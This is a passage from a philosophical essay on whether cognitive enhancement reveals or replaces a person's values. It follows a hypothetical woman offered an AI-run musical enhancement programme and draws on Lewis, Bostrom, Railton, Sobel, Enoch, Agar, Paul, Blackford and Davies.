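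People may also differ in what they would value under ideal conditions. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this failure to converge a recurring problem for dispositional theories. Mara can avoid part of it by speaking only for herself, because then it doesn't matter whether a neighbour perfectly acquainted with fugues would care for them. She will still have a problem if her own dispositions conflict.

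### Values nobody can appreciate yet

Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, uses Lewis's theory to answer the worry that posthuman values are foreign to us, and that anyone who pursues them must abandon the values we have. The worry is a natural one. Chimpanzees lack the intelligence to understand human ambitions, philosophies and relationships, and Bostrom suspects that we may be equally unable to grasp posthuman concerns.

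Bostrom rejects the inference. He takes Lewis's ideal conditions to be perfect acquaintance with a thing and the clearest possible thinking about it. People fall short of these conditions because they deliberate imperfectly and lack some of the faculties that full acquaintance requires. Certain features of posthuman life may therefore be values for us now, because of our present dispositions, even though we neither want them nor want to want them. Bostrom concludes that transhumanists need not favour posthumans over humans. They can say that the way to favour humans is to help them realize their ideals, some of which may lie beyond what human biology allows.

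This claim is only about what is possible, and Lewis's theory can't show that any such values exist. With perfect acquaintance, Mara might find fugues tedious, and the programme would then show that she had been right to leave them alone. To predict a better outcome, the AI would need evidence about her as she is now. It might notice that she slows down whenever she passes a church where someone is practising the organ, or that she most enjoys the pub when she is following four people talking at once.

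Bostrom also considers whether the person who benefits from enhancement would be the same person who began it. He compares this to an old puzzle about heaven. If souls lose many of their earlier attributes when they enter, a sceptic may doubt that the people who arrive are the people who died. He thinks adding capacities threatens identity less than removing them, and points out that education can transform someone's intellectual life without ending her existence. This is a good reason to think that Mara would survive the programme, but it doesn't show that her dispositions would. A religious convert remains the same person, yet she may come to value things she had no disposition to value before.

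### Wanting for oneself and wanting for another

Several other theories identify a person's good with what she would want if she were better informed. Sobel traces them to Mill's competent judges and to Henry Sidgwick, who wrote of a person with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting her wish would be like. The theories differ in how they improve the person and in which of the improved person's desires they use to define her good.

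In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive if a person repeatedly and vividly brought the relevant facts to mind, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Suppose Mara avoids composing because a teacher once laughed at one of her tunes. If her aversion would fade once she had reminded herself often enough that the teacher laughed at everybody's tunes, Brandt would call it irrational.

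The economist John Harsanyi based welfare on a person's true preferences, which can differ from those her choices show. A post on the forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, quotes him defining them as the preferences a person would have if she had all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. If Mara turned the programme down because she was exhausted and had misread the terms, her refusal would not express a true preference.

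However, a fully informed person doesn't need everything an ordinary person needs. The LessWrong post gives the example of a man who wants to go to the cinema. Looking up the start time would be good for him, but a fully informed version of him would already know it and so wouldn't want to look it up. If what is good for the man were whatever his informed version wanted to do, looking up the start time would not be good for him.

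Peter Railton's 1986 theory avoids this by treating the informed self as an imagined advisor to the actual one. It holds that a person's good is what he would want his actual self to want if he had full and vivid information about his situation and made no errors of reasoning. Connie Rosati later called such accounts ideal advisor theories.

The enhanced Mara wants to spend her own evenings composing, but if the AI asked what she wanted for an unenhanced Mara, she might well say football. Without the new musical sense, composing would mean three muddled hours at a keyboard, and she would lose her old friends. The enhanced Mara can give that advice and still go back to her trio without inconsistency, because the advice is for someone who can't hear what she hears.

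Mara's delight in composing wouldn't by itself show that she should have the programme. The enhanced Mara might want her earlier self to accept it and then compose. Or she might love her music and still think the friendships were worth more than what replaced them. Railton's theory depends on what she would advise her earlier self to do, which an AI would leave out if it reported only how much she would enjoy composing.

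### Whether anyone could know enough to advise

An ideal advisor has to know what each available life would be like. In a 1994 paper, Sobel argued that only someone who has lived certain lives can evaluate them, and that living one life can prevent a person from experiencing another without bias. In his example, someone who has had many kisses can no longer experience one as if it were her first. Mara's advisor faces the same obstacle because she has heard the voices in a fugue and would have to know what an argument about the offside rule is like for someone who never has.

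One way around the problem would be to wipe the advisor's memory after each life and restore all the memories at the end. Sobel objected that suddenly remembering a life, with an outlook shaped by many other lives, may be very unlike having lived it. The procedure might also drive her mad. Stipulating that she stays sane may not help, because anyone who could stay sane through it might be too different from Mara to speak for her.

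Sobel had two further objections. The first is that a person's outlook changes as she ages, so an informed Mara of thirty and an informed Mara of seventy might give conflicting advice. The second is that an advisor who has known far better lives might look at the ordinary one as we would look at our own lives after severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. She would be judging that life by how far it fell short of the better ones, though it might be quite good in itself. Even a milder form of this bias would matter here, because the enhanced Mara may be able to see the football evenings only as time spent not hearing things.

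The LessWrong post offers a partial reply, inspired by Bostrom's idea of a parliament. An AI would simulate many versions of a person, developed from different starting times and along different paths, and let them vote and trade with one another. Nobody would have to remember several lives at once, and the voting would combine the conflicting voices. The post concedes that no member could compare her life with all the others and that the bias against ordinary lives might remain. The result would also depend on which versions were included. If nine of Mara's ten delegates had been through the programme, we would expect the vote to favour it.

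Their reply works better for estimating what people value than for defining a person's good. They discuss it in connection with coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what humanity would wish if it knew more, thought faster and had matured together. There, an AI would use the parliament to make an estimate, which can be useful even if it contains mistakes. Railton, however, was trying to define a person's good. If his definition depends on a mind that couldn't exist, adding more simulated minds doesn't repair it.

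David Velleman's 1988 criticism of Brandt would apply even to a mind with unlimited capacity. A person can represent the same facts in words, pictures or metaphors, and each representation may arouse different desires. Mara could read an accurate account of how many hours a composer spends revising, or watch an accurate film of a first performance. She might want to compose after the film but not after the account. Requiring her to know "all the facts" doesn't determine which she should have in mind when she decides. She could take in both, but then the order might affect what she wants.

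Sobel groups Don Loeb's 1995 paper with Velleman's, Rosati's and his own because all four philosophers doubted that anyone could have a perfect forecast of every life open to her. He adds that they all took such a forecast to be the purpose of full information, so its impossibility would damage the theory. He still thinks informed-desire accounts of well-being are the most plausible available. His position is reasonable if we settle for less than a perfect forecast. Mara doesn't need to rank every life she might lead, and a fairly accurate idea of two of them would help her a good deal.

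Rosati also questioned the advisor's authority. In Murphy's (1999) summary, she argues that whatever a person needed to assess the possible ways of life would change her so much that her desires would no longer be normative for the person she had been. Murphy compares this with the complaint about Rawls that agreements between imaginary contractors don't bind real people, and treats both as difficulties rather than decisive objections. If the advisor's wishes bind Mara, it is because the advisor is a version of her, and every addition that improves the advisor's knowledge may weaken that claim.

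Sobel's defence of Railton partly answers this. Railton wanted an account on which nobody's good is "intolerably alienating" to her, and Sobel denies that this limits her good to what she already wants. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" appeals to the child's own tastes. Visitors to a town ask locals with similar tastes where to eat, and only a very odd visitor would find the resulting desires threateningly alien. In both cases, the advice leaves the person's tastes unchanged. Mara's programme may change the tastes themselves, so the comparison supports it only to the extent that it does not change them.

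### Why correct anyone's desires?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raises a problem for every theory that replaces actual desires with informed ones. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that your watch has a good battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, a better battery would not make it more accurate. Subjectivists hold that a person's desires make things good for her, so Enoch asks why they should want to correct those desires.

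Subjectivists need to depart from actual desires. Sobel mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. A theory that counts the marriage as good for her because she wants it looks plainly wrong. But Enoch thinks that appealing instead to the desires people would have if they were informed, just to avoid such results, is ad hoc. The natural reason to correct desires, as with an instrument, is that they track something independent of them, and subjectivists have denied that there is anything independent to track.

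If Enoch is right, the claim that the programme reveals Mara's values is hard to defend. Improving her hearing would make sense because it would let her detect how good composing is, but composing would have been good whatever she was disposed to want, as an objective-list theorist might say. The programme would therefore have revealed a fact about composing instead of one of her values.

Sobel answers with the example of an ice cream taste test. Testers clean the taster's palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure that toothpaste isn't affecting the taste. They are trying to give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour, and they can do this without believing that one flavour is objectively the best or knowing in advance which should win. What a flavour is like is an ordinary fact, not a value judgement. According to Sobel, informed desires deserve authority for the same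 reason. A desire based on a false picture is directed at the thing as the person imagines it, so in that sense the woman doesn't really want to marry the man she would be marrying.

He also finds it hard to believe that the procedure is rigged. Critics often complain that nobody could know what a fully informed person would want, and a theorist who wanted to guarantee particular answers would be unlikely to choose a procedure whose answers are so hard to know.

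Someone might reply that the test only finds a means to an end the taster already had, since he wanted a flavour he would enjoy. Donald Hubin's theory is similar. It relies on people's actual intrinsic desires, meaning what they want for its own sake, and treats disappointment with something as a sign that the person never desired it intrinsically. On this approach, Mara may already have an intrinsic desire to be absorbed in something difficult with people she likes. The programme could then show her that composing for a trio would satisfy that desire. She would have learned how to get what she already values, which is much less than Bostrom had in mind.

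Enoch rejected Sobel's answer in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He had already conceded that his argument doesn't apply to theorists who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value, and Svavarsdóttir thinks Lewis's theory might be defensible as such a proposal. Sobel's answer seems good as far as information goes, but it justifies less than a defender of enhancement might hope. It supports changes that give a person a more accurate impression of an option, but not changes in how she responds once the impression is accurate. For example, if a laboratory operated on its tasters' tongues until they preferred pistachio, it would not have found out which flavour they liked best.

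### No rational agent underneath

The argument so far assumes that removing Mara's ignorance and mistakes would leave a definite set of preferences. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden challenged this assumption in a 2016 paper. When people choose inconsistently, behavioural welfare economists often treat the inconsistency as error and try to reconstruct what those people would have chosen without it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call this preference purification, and argue that it imagines a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. They find no good psychological grounds for believing in this inner agent, and they deny that correct reasoning must produce the same preferences in every context.

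Suppose Mara wants football when the AI asks her on a Friday, on the way to the pub, but wants to learn composing when it asks on a Sunday after a concert. She may have her facts right and reason correctly on both days. If so, correcting errors would not change either preference. Mara could appeal to a meta-preference, perhaps for her Sunday outlook over her Friday one, but she may not have one, or it may also change with the day.

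Even if the criticism is right, people can have hidden preferences. The LessWrong post describes someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. He wants water, and anyone who stops him is acting on a preference he plainly has. Some of Mara's values may be that definite, but others aren't yet settled. If an AI told her what she really wanted in an unsettled case, it would be deciding for her, even if it sincerely described its answer as a discovery.

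### Facts, errors and a new musical sense

The upgrades in Mara's programme differ in how much of her they leave in place, so it helps to consider them separately. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, which describes Yudkowsky's theory, lists three ways to extend a person's present decision-making: knowing more, considering more arguments, and having better self-understanding and self-control. The list doesn't include gaining a new sense, although Bostrom's discussion of missing faculties plainly does.

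Suppose first that the AI gives Mara only facts. She thinks of composing as silent, solitary work, and the AI tells her that a group of beginners meets nearby every Tuesday to play one another's drafts and argue about them. She discovers that she would like to want to go. This looks like a value she already had, since she has always loved arguing with friends about something they all know well. In a similar example from Arbital, a friend asks for orange juice, there is none in the refrigerator, and you bring lemonade because you think he would want it if he knew there was no orange juice.

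The AI could also truthfully tell Mara that she would prefer composing after the full programme, but that leaves open whether the preference would come from her present dispositions. Svavarsdóttir suggests why hearing this might not satisfy her even if the preference did come from them. People may ask what has value because they want to go through the thinking and feeling for themselves. An oracle who gave them the answer would then be as unwelcome as someone who names the murderer when the reader is on page one of a thriller. If they only wanted the right answer, the oracle would save them trouble.

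Now suppose that the AI corrects errors and adds no facts. Mara has concluded from one bad school report that she has no ear for music, and she sometimes goes to the pub in the rain only because she has already paid for the quiz. When the AI points out the faulty inferences, she agrees. Whatever she then wants was probably hers already, because the correction relies on standards of reasoning that she accepts. But the AI could also class her loyalty to her friends as an error, on the grounds that past evenings can't be recovered and should not influence future ones. If Mara thinks that a shared past is a reason to keep turning up, removing the "error" would remove one of her values. Her agreement before the correction is a better guide than her agreement afterwards, because the correction removes the habit of mind that might have led her to object.

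The new musical sense is harder to classify. Lewis's ideal conditions include accurate powers of imagination as well as knowledge of the facts, and Mara can't currently imagine a fugue as a musician hears it. Bostrom's claim that missing faculties can hide our values from us therefore fits the spirit of the theory. But an upgrade could both let Mara hear four voices where she used to hear clutter and make her love what she hears. If she came to love the music after an upgrade that changed only her hearing, that love would be her own response, whereas an upgrade that also made her love it would mean the AI had supplied the response.

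Lewis's later paper *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) helps to separate the two. It discusses cases in which testing for a disposition would itself create or destroy it. One example is a dead wire connected to a device that makes it live whenever something touches it. Anyone who touched the wire would get a shock, even though it isn't live now. Lewis proposed that a thing has a disposition only if an inner property it already has would last long enough to help cause the response. By that standard, Mara is already disposed to want to compose only if something in her now would last through the programme and help cause that desire.

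Without such a condition, it is far too easy to count an enhancement as revealing a person's values. One implant might make Mara adore counterpoint, another the sound of drills, and a third might leave her indifferent to all sound. After each, she would want to want something different. If every result counted as revealing her values, she would already value whatever any device could make her value, and composing would have no better claim to be one of her existing values than listening to drills.

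Lewis admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, though he denies that it quite implies this. Arbital takes a firmer position, holding that what is right for a person to do is fixed by extending her mind as it now is, so a pill that made her want to kill people would not make killing right. Pleasures are less clear-cut, because a pill that made Mara like olives might well make olives good for her afterwards, though they would not have been among her values before she took it.

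A defender of Bostrom can accept the condition and say that an upgrade should change only what acquaintance requires. For moderate enhancement, the AI could roughly check this by playing each voice of the fugue from a separate loudspeaker, slowing it down and letting Mara follow one line at a time, without changing her brain. If she asked to hear it again and was glad that she wanted to, that would be good evidence that the programme would build on a disposition she already had. If she stayed bored, the question would remain open, because the loudspeakers might be a poor substitute for the new sense.

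Bostrom recommends something like this when he says that careful, incremental exploration may be indispensable for learning which parts of ourselves we would be willing to give up. But a disposition may not survive a series of small steps, since each step could alter Mara's tastes a little and leave her content with the change. And if the music is beyond human hearing, Mara as she is now couldn't hear even a simplified version of it. The AI would have to alter her hearing first, and it might be unable to tell which alterations would leave her tastes unchanged.

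## The case that enhancement replaces a person's values

If the programme changes Mara's tastes along with her hearing, she may come to approve of her new life by standards she doesn't hold now. Agar thinks radical enhancement would have this effect, and he wrote two books against it, *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). He defends moderate enhancement, but he thinks advocates of radical enhancement overlook much of what people would lose, and those people might no longer mind the loss.

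### Being glad afterwards

McBain (2014) notes in *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"* that a transformative change in Agar's sense both causes and justifies a person's new evaluations. So the enhanced Mara may be right, given what she has become, to find the football evenings worthless, and the present Mara may be just as right to treasure them.

Agar's favourite illustration is the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take people over while they sleep. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the victims as keeping all their personal memories but acquiring the aliens' values. They can no longer love or feel ambition, and they think life is much better without rejection and failure. They also cooperate more easily than humans do, and they quickly start converting everyone else. According to *Enhancement and the conservative bias* (Davies 2017), Agar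 claims that being one of these "pod people" is not objectively bad, since they are satisfied with their lot, but that it would still be a mistake for a human being to become one, even if she knew that she would afterwards have reason to be glad.

Agar (2018), in *Transformative change in Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, turns this into a general rule that someone considering a transformative change should give priority to the attitudes she has beforehand over those she can expect to have afterwards. The reason is that if the change alters the standard by which she judges her life, being glad afterwards doesn't show that she chose rightly.

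Mara's gladness afterwards might be only weak evidence that the programme was right for her, as some invented figures show. Suppose she thinks it equally likely to be right or wrong for her by her present standards. Suppose also that it makes nearly everybody glad, so that she has a 95 per cent chance of being glad if it is right for her and a 90 per cent chance if it is wrong. Learning that she would be glad should then raise her confidence that it is right from 50 per cent to just over 51. Learning that she would regret it should lower her confidence to 33 per cent, because regret is twice as likely if the programme is wrong. An AI that could promise only that she would be glad would therefore give her almost no help in deciding whether to accept.

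McBain reports that Agar considers many transformative changes "rationally irreversible", meaning that the person may no longer be able to see that she made a mistake. Even if the enhanced Mara had a switch that would undo the whole programme, she might never think of pressing it.

The film makes the conclusion look easier to reach than it is. Pod people lose the ability to love, and an objective-list theorist would count that as a loss whatever standard the pod people ended up with. A viewer's horror may therefore have little to do with changing standards. Davies also describes the aliens as replacing their victims. If so, the victims have an ordinary reason to resist, because they would die. Mara, by contrast, would survive the programme and gain an ability.

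The Notre Dame reviewer raises a more troubling objection. He points out that the film appeared at the height of American anti-Communism, and that anti-Communists, Romans confronted with Christianity and southern segregationists all saw the changes they resisted as threats to their fundamental values. A segregationist who followed Agar's rule would have given priority to the attitudes he held before integration. Agar could reply that his rule concerns what is good for the person choosing, and that morality can require a change that prudence doesn't recommend. But a segregationist might well have been happier with less fear and hatred, and his earlier attitudes would have kept him from seeing that. Agar accepts that some transformative changes are positive, such as a child's growing up, so he needs a standard that doesn't shift with the person to tell them from the negative ones.

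### Present and later preferences

The philosopher L. A. Paul gave this problem its best-known form in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Blackford (2021) summarizes her account in *Destiny and Desire*. A transformative experience teaches a person something she could learn only by having it, and also changes the standards by which she evaluates it. Someone deciding whether to have such an experience must therefore choose between the preferences she has now and the ones she would have later.

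Suppose Mara now rates a life of football evenings at 8 and a life of composing at 3, but would rate them at 2 and 9 after enhancement. The programme would leave her 5 points worse off by her present ratings and 7 points better off by her later ones. She can't subtract the loss from the gain, because a point on her present scale may not equal a point on her later one, and preference theorists disagree about how to combine the two sets of ratings.

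Under Agar's rule, Mara should go by the 5. Prudent people do take account of wants they don't yet have, for example by buying food today because they will be hungry tomorrow, and one might object that Mara should do the same. But she will be hungry tomorrow whatever she does, whereas she will come to love composing only if she takes the programme. If she refuses, she won't be left with an unmet desire to compose. This is a good reason to treat the two kinds of future want differently, though it doesn't show that the later ratings count for nothing if she accepts.

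Paul's other condition also raises a problem for Agar's rule. Mara's 3 for composing is partly a guess, because she has never heard what she would compose. She may have rated it low because she wants other things from life, or only because she can't imagine what composing would be like. Agar's rule is much more plausible if it gives priority to her present values rather than her present guesses, but she may not be able to tell which produced the 3.

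Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, discusses childhood as the obvious counterexample. Responsible parents won't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, however well the child argues, because the future adult will be better informed and may reject the choice. So a later self can have authority over an earlier one. Agar answers that most children expect to grow up and want to. Adults who expected to undergo radical enhancement would be in the same position, and should judge their present choices by what their enhanced selves would know. Adults who don't expect it can reject the authority of an enhanced judge who dismisses their love for a spouse or a lifelong passion for Jane Austen.

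This answer can't settle Mara's decision, because whether she expects to be enhanced depends on what she decides. The enhanced Mara's recommendation of the programme has authority only if Mara is already leaning towards accepting. Agar also thinks it would be unwise for a child to take a "Peter Pan" pill and stay a child for ever, presumably even if the child would love to. According to Davies, his reason is that adulthood brings relative stability and the resources to make final, decisive plans. An advocate of enhancement could say that posthuman life would bring still better resources for planning, so Agar must explain why the authority of later selves stops at human adulthood.

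### Human standards and the worth of chess

He explains this by treating value as relative to a species. In *Humanity's End* he defines species relativism as the view that members of one species can properly value experiences and ways of existing that lack value for members of another. In his letter to Danaher he says there is nothing objectively inferior about being a posthuman or a chimpanzee, but that his own values make it wrong for him to become either.

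Agar describes two ways of valuing an enhancement. Under what he calls the objective ideal, an enhancement is worth more the more it raises a capacity. Under the anthropocentric ideal, its worth depends on human standards, so a smaller improvement can be worth more than a larger one. He supports the anthropocentric ideal with the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between external and internal goods. Chess, for example, has external goods, such as prize money and glory, that people can get in other ways, and internal goods that come only from playing it.

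The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov, stored 700,000 games and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. A player with a brain chip of the same capacity could match Deep Blue. But Agar argues that she would lack Kasparov's experience of developing his talent over many years, and that chess would become pointless if every player had the chip.

McBain reports that Agar expects internal goods to increase with ability up to a certain level and then decline. Agar's explanation draws on a theory that people understand one another's experiences by simulating them. Somebody who has kicked a ball can get a faint idea of what it is like to be Lionel Messi, but not of what it would be like to be a robotically enhanced Messi. Agar thinks people value a performance less when they can no longer imagine what it is like to give it.

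Agar would judge an enhancement by weighing both kinds of good. Suppose the moderate version of Mara's programme brought her 4 units of external goods, such as commissions and applause, and 8 of internal goods, while the radical version brought 10 units of external goods and 1 of internal goods. The moderate version would be better, with a total of 12 against 11, even though the radical version would raise her ability further. Different figures would reverse the result, and Agar accepts that the external goods of radical enhancement could be enormous, since brilliant scientists might cure cancer. But people may be able to get many of these goods without changing themselves. Mara can listen to music an AI has composed, just as a chess player can learn from Deep Blue without having it in her head.

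The decline in internal goods is harder to establish, because it is a decline in what unenhanced people can imagine and care about. A player with the chip might find satisfactions in her own chess that nobody else can imagine. The Notre Dame reviewer expects that people brilliant enough to be bored by our hardest problems would find harder ones. Agar can accept this and still say that such satisfactions aren't valuable for us, so his argument about chess depends on his species relativism.

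Blackford doubts that there is a human standard rich enough to support Agar's argument. People everywhere value security, love their kin and feel some empathy for others, but beyond that their values vary a great deal. The shared values needn't include remaining human, and they might even favour radical enhancement, because it may be natural for human beings to chafe at their limitations. Davies goes further and thinks that Agar's argument needn't appeal to the species at all. He imagines a young radical who fears that she will grow up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. Ruthless capitalism is perfectly human, but she has reason to resist it now even if she would be content with it later. Conversely, becoming a pod person might not be so bad for someone who is deeply troubled by her emotions and longs to be rid of them.

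Davies's revision makes Agar's case stronger, because the case no longer needs a list of values that all human beings share. It also makes the case less general, because it gives Mara no reason not to leave her present self behind if she wants to.

### Keeping what one already has

The revised argument still needs a reason for Mara to keep what she values now if something better is on offer. G. A. Cohen supplied one in his defence of what he called a conservative bias. As Davies describes it, Cohen held that we have reason not to destroy a valuable thing, such as a beautiful statue, even to replace it with a more valuable one. We should cherish the thing for itself and its history, as well as for the amount of value in it. Cohen accepted that a large enough gain can outweigh the reason to preserve it.

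The bias is most convincing for personal relationships. People don't drop their friends when they meet others who are funnier or kinder, and Davies thinks that anyone willing to do so may not understand what friendship is. Companionship is an internal good of friendship in general, but people also want it from the particular friends they share a past with. *Human Enhancement and the Story of Job* (2017), by Agar and McDonald, argues that losing relationships gives almost everyone a compelling reason to reject too much enhancement. In the Bible, Job's ten children die and he later has ten more. Few readers would say that the second ten made up for the first, even though he had as many children as before.

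Agar describes two ways radical cognitive enhancement might end a marriage. If only one partner undergoes it, she may lose interest in what the couple used to enjoy and come to relate to her husband as an adult relates to a child. If both do, their new interests may diverge.

Davies doubts that the changes would be as large as Agar predicts. Agar offers no positive reason to think that a couple with equally enhanced minds would drift apart. A music lover might abandon Bach for something far more complex, but she would probably still love music, and so might her partner. An unequally enhanced couple might still have things to share, because sport, sex, conversation, food and travel suit a wide range of minds. The enhanced Mara might enjoy a monthly football evening as a break from complex music.

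Still, Davies grants that radical enhancement could endanger relationships. Marriages can survive one partner's dementia, but a partner with dementia needs care and is less aware of the cognitive gap. Radical enhancement would also create a wider gap than any couple has yet faced. He concludes that people who care about their present relationships have some reason to avoid radical enhancement, though not a decisive one. He notes that the danger arises only when the enhancement is very powerful, and its benefits may then outweigh the danger.

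Davies also distinguishes two ways of losing a motive. Suppose Petra wants to hunt tigers. If she gives up the idea because hunting them is illegal, she may still wish she could, but if she gives it up because she now thinks hunting is cruel, she no longer has that wish. In the same way, if Mara stopped going to the pub because rehearsals fell on the same night, she would miss her friends and might move the rehearsal. If she stopped because her friends no longer seemed worth the time, she would have no motive to make time for them again. Davies thinks radical cognitive enhancement threatens to produce this second kind of change.

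Cohen's bias doesn't count against every enhancement. Davies cites Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, who observed that some enhancements respect existing value and that others may be necessary to preserve it. If Mara's memory were failing, a programme that restored it could save the friendships.

### Aspiration and adventure

Blackford agrees with Agar that people have no alternative to choosing by the values they have now. But he argues that those values already include some openness to change, so this doesn't count against every change of values. People train as doctors, have children, join the army and set out to become experts on classical music, knowing they will care about different things afterwards. Agar's conclusion would follow easily if people valued keeping their values exactly as they are, but Blackford thinks few do.

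He draws here on Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018), a book about how people come to have values that they lack at the start. On Blackford's simplified account, a person can want to have whatever values go with a role, without yet knowing exactly what they are. Children who want to be adults, for example, sense that adults have different priorities and want to grow up anyway. If Mara wished that she could love fugues as musicians do, her later love of them would fulfil that wish, and Agar could hardly call it foreign to her. She has to have the wish already, and the AI can't supply it by forecasting that she would be glad.

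Openness of this kind usually has limits. A person may welcome new tastes and even new politics but be horrified at the thought of no longer loving her children. Blackford himself says that enhancement should not undermine people's empathy or social bonds, and Davies has a similar worry.

He also concedes that radical enhancement differs from medical school. An aspiring doctor has met doctors, and can find mentors and self-help books. Nobody has yet undergone radical enhancement, so anyone who chose it would be entering territory that is "doubly unknown", since it would transform her in a way that no one has observed. Blackford says this makes it, in Callard's terms, more like an adventure than an aspiration. He compares it to a young American's trip to Europe to "find herself", except that the traveller can expect some safety and predictability. Mara has the conservatoire students as rough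 models for the moderate version of her programme, but she has no models for the radical version.

Blackford expects this to change in a society where many people are already radically enhanced. Enhanced people could correct Mara's misconceptions and tell her which of her interests would probably fade. But if they recommended enhancement because they were glad of it, she would still have the same reason for doubt, since pod people also eagerly recommend their own transformation.

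Blackford's historical argument has the same problem. He suggests that if our ancestors had foreseen the future, they might have prevented changes that now seem beneficial, such as the decline of many sexual taboos and of many reasons once given for going to war. But we judge these changes by values they helped to give us, so our approval alone can't show that our ancestors would have been wrong to object. We would need to point to something they also cared about, such as the number of young men killed in war.

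### Whether less would be better

Someone who refuses a safe increase in intelligence may prefer whatever she is used to. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a check for this status quo bias. According to the definition quoted in EA Forum's *The reversal test*, anyone who thinks that changing some parameter would have bad overall consequences should consider changing it in the opposite direction. If she thinks that would be bad too, she has to explain why both changes would be bad. Bostrom and Ord argue, in a passage quoted in LessWrong's *reversal test*, that when a parameter could take many values, very few of them can be local optima (values from which any small change is for the worse). It would be surprising if the actual value happened to be one of them, which is why she needs to give an explanation.

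Mara doesn't want to remember less or hear less in music. If she also doesn't want to remember or hear more, she needs to explain why her present level is the right one. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the consequentialist case for cognitive enhancement is very strong once status quo bias is removed.

They also accept that people can often meet the challenge, and Mara may be able to. Someone may not want to move a hundred miles north or south, even if she doesn't think her town is in the best spot in the country, because moving either way would mean losing her friends there. Mara's friendships likewise grew up around her present abilities, so her history with her present level makes it special to her. This is Cohen's point about existing value, and it supports only as much resistance as the friendships warrant. If a slightly better memory wouldn't harm her friendships, they give her no reason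 to refuse it.

The test has even less force against Agar, who doesn't claim that people's present abilities are the best they could have. He favours moderate increases and gives a reason why the benefits should decline somewhere beyond the human range. That reason may be weak, but to reject it a critic has to argue that he is wrong about internal goods.

### Small steps

Because sudden, radical change seems so hazardous, Blackford recommends reaching radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, taking stock and deciding how to proceed at successive points along the way. Weak transhumanism is a development of the same idea, in which the moderate enhancement that Agar approves of is repeated. A society would adopt one moderate enhancement, wait until it had become normal, and then decide democratically whether to adopt another. After enough generations, people would have capacities that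 look radical to us now, though no adult would have undergone a radical change. Some of the enhancements would have to come before birth or in early childhood, when a person has few settled values to lose. The society would stop if the only available next step were radical.

This plan would allow Mara herself only the moderate version, so it would protect her friendships fairly well. Values would be replaced between generations instead of within one life, and it is less clear that anybody could complain about that. Parents often mind when their children don't share their values, but few people think they have a claim on the values of their descendants three centuries later. Agar notes in his letter that some people might accept children who would predictably view them as "contemptibly primitive", while others would see this as an obstacle to a worthwhile relationship. Small steps between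 generations would spare parents and children most of this problem.

The case is different if one adult takes all the steps herself. Suppose the AI offers Mara ten small upgrades, each of which would make her life a little more musical and a little less sociable. Her possible lives run from 0, her present one, to 10. At every stage, she likes the next life best. She gives it 10 points, and scores every other life at 10 minus the square of its distance from that one. At the start, she gives 10 points to life 1, 9 to her present life and 6 to life 3. After the first upgrade, she likes life 2 best. Each upgrade gains her one point by the standard she holds when she chooses it, and she never regrets a choice. But by the standard she started with, life 10 scores minus 71, which is 80 points worse than staying where she was.

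She can therefore approve of every step without approving of the overall change, because she judges each step by a different standard. Davies describes a young couple, deeply in love, who go into politics. Over the years they gradually drift apart, until they stay married only to reassure voters, and they end up regarding their early love as naïve. Davies thinks that if they had foreseen this at the start, they would have had strong reasons to resist it.

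An anonymous reviewer of Davies's paper suggested that only sudden losses are regrettable, since lovers who drift apart over several years deserve less pity than lovers who wake up indifferent. The couple in politics seem to show otherwise, though gradual change does, as Davies mentions, have the advantage of giving partners time to influence each other's development. Agar's letter makes a similar point by comparing enhancement to dementia, which people should try to prevent even when it comes on slowly. The comparison shows that slowness doesn't make a bad change good, but it can't show that enhancement is a bad change, because dementia destroys abilities that enhancement would increase.

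The example of the ten upgrades shows that Mara can't justify the whole series by adding up her approvals along the way. To endorse all of it in advance, she needs a present value that covers it, such as an aspiration to be a composer or a willingness to follow her tastes wherever careful steps may lead. But the example doesn't prove that she should refuse the first upgrade. Most people go through a similar series of changes in their lives. A six-year-old would be appalled by an evening of her own life at forty, and nobody concludes that she shouldn't grow up.

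Mara could also stop partway. Agar fears that if enhancement is good for a person, prudence may require her to continue without end, so that she never reaches the stability of adult life. Davies replies by imagining an infinitely long beach that gets slightly better the further one walks. People who always walk on never get to enjoy the beach, but most would sit down at some point, even with no special reason for choosing that spot. Mara could likewise stop after three upgrades. It would be safer to choose the number beforehand, because after the third she will like the fourth life best.

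### What stocktaking can repair

Regular stocktaking would catch many mistakes. If the second upgrade gave Mara headaches, or if the AI had promised she would still enjoy the pub and she didn't, she would notice and could stop. Stocktaking would also catch losses she still minded. If she missed her friends, she could ring them, move a rehearsal or ask the AI to reverse the last step.

It is much worse at catching a change in what she minds. At each review she would judge the upgrade by the values it had left her with, so she would usually approve of it. Comparing each stage with the beginning, instead of with the stage before, would partly fix this. Before the first upgrade, Mara could write down what she would hate to stop caring about and ask two friends to read it back to her every year. She could also bind herself in advance, much as Davies's young radical might make it harder for her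 later, capitalist self to get her way. For instance, Mara might agree that the upgrades will stop if she misses the pub for three months running.

The document would show her that she had changed, but not whether she had changed for the worse. The enhanced Mara might read it as an adult reads a childhood promise never to kiss anyone, and she might be right to. Her approval of the result would not be enough to decide the question. She would also need to know whether the upgrades had improved her judgement or only altered her preferences. When a whole society adopts the upgrades over several generations, each generation compares the latest one with the world it grew up in, and by the fifth upgrade there may be nobody left to consult who held the original values.

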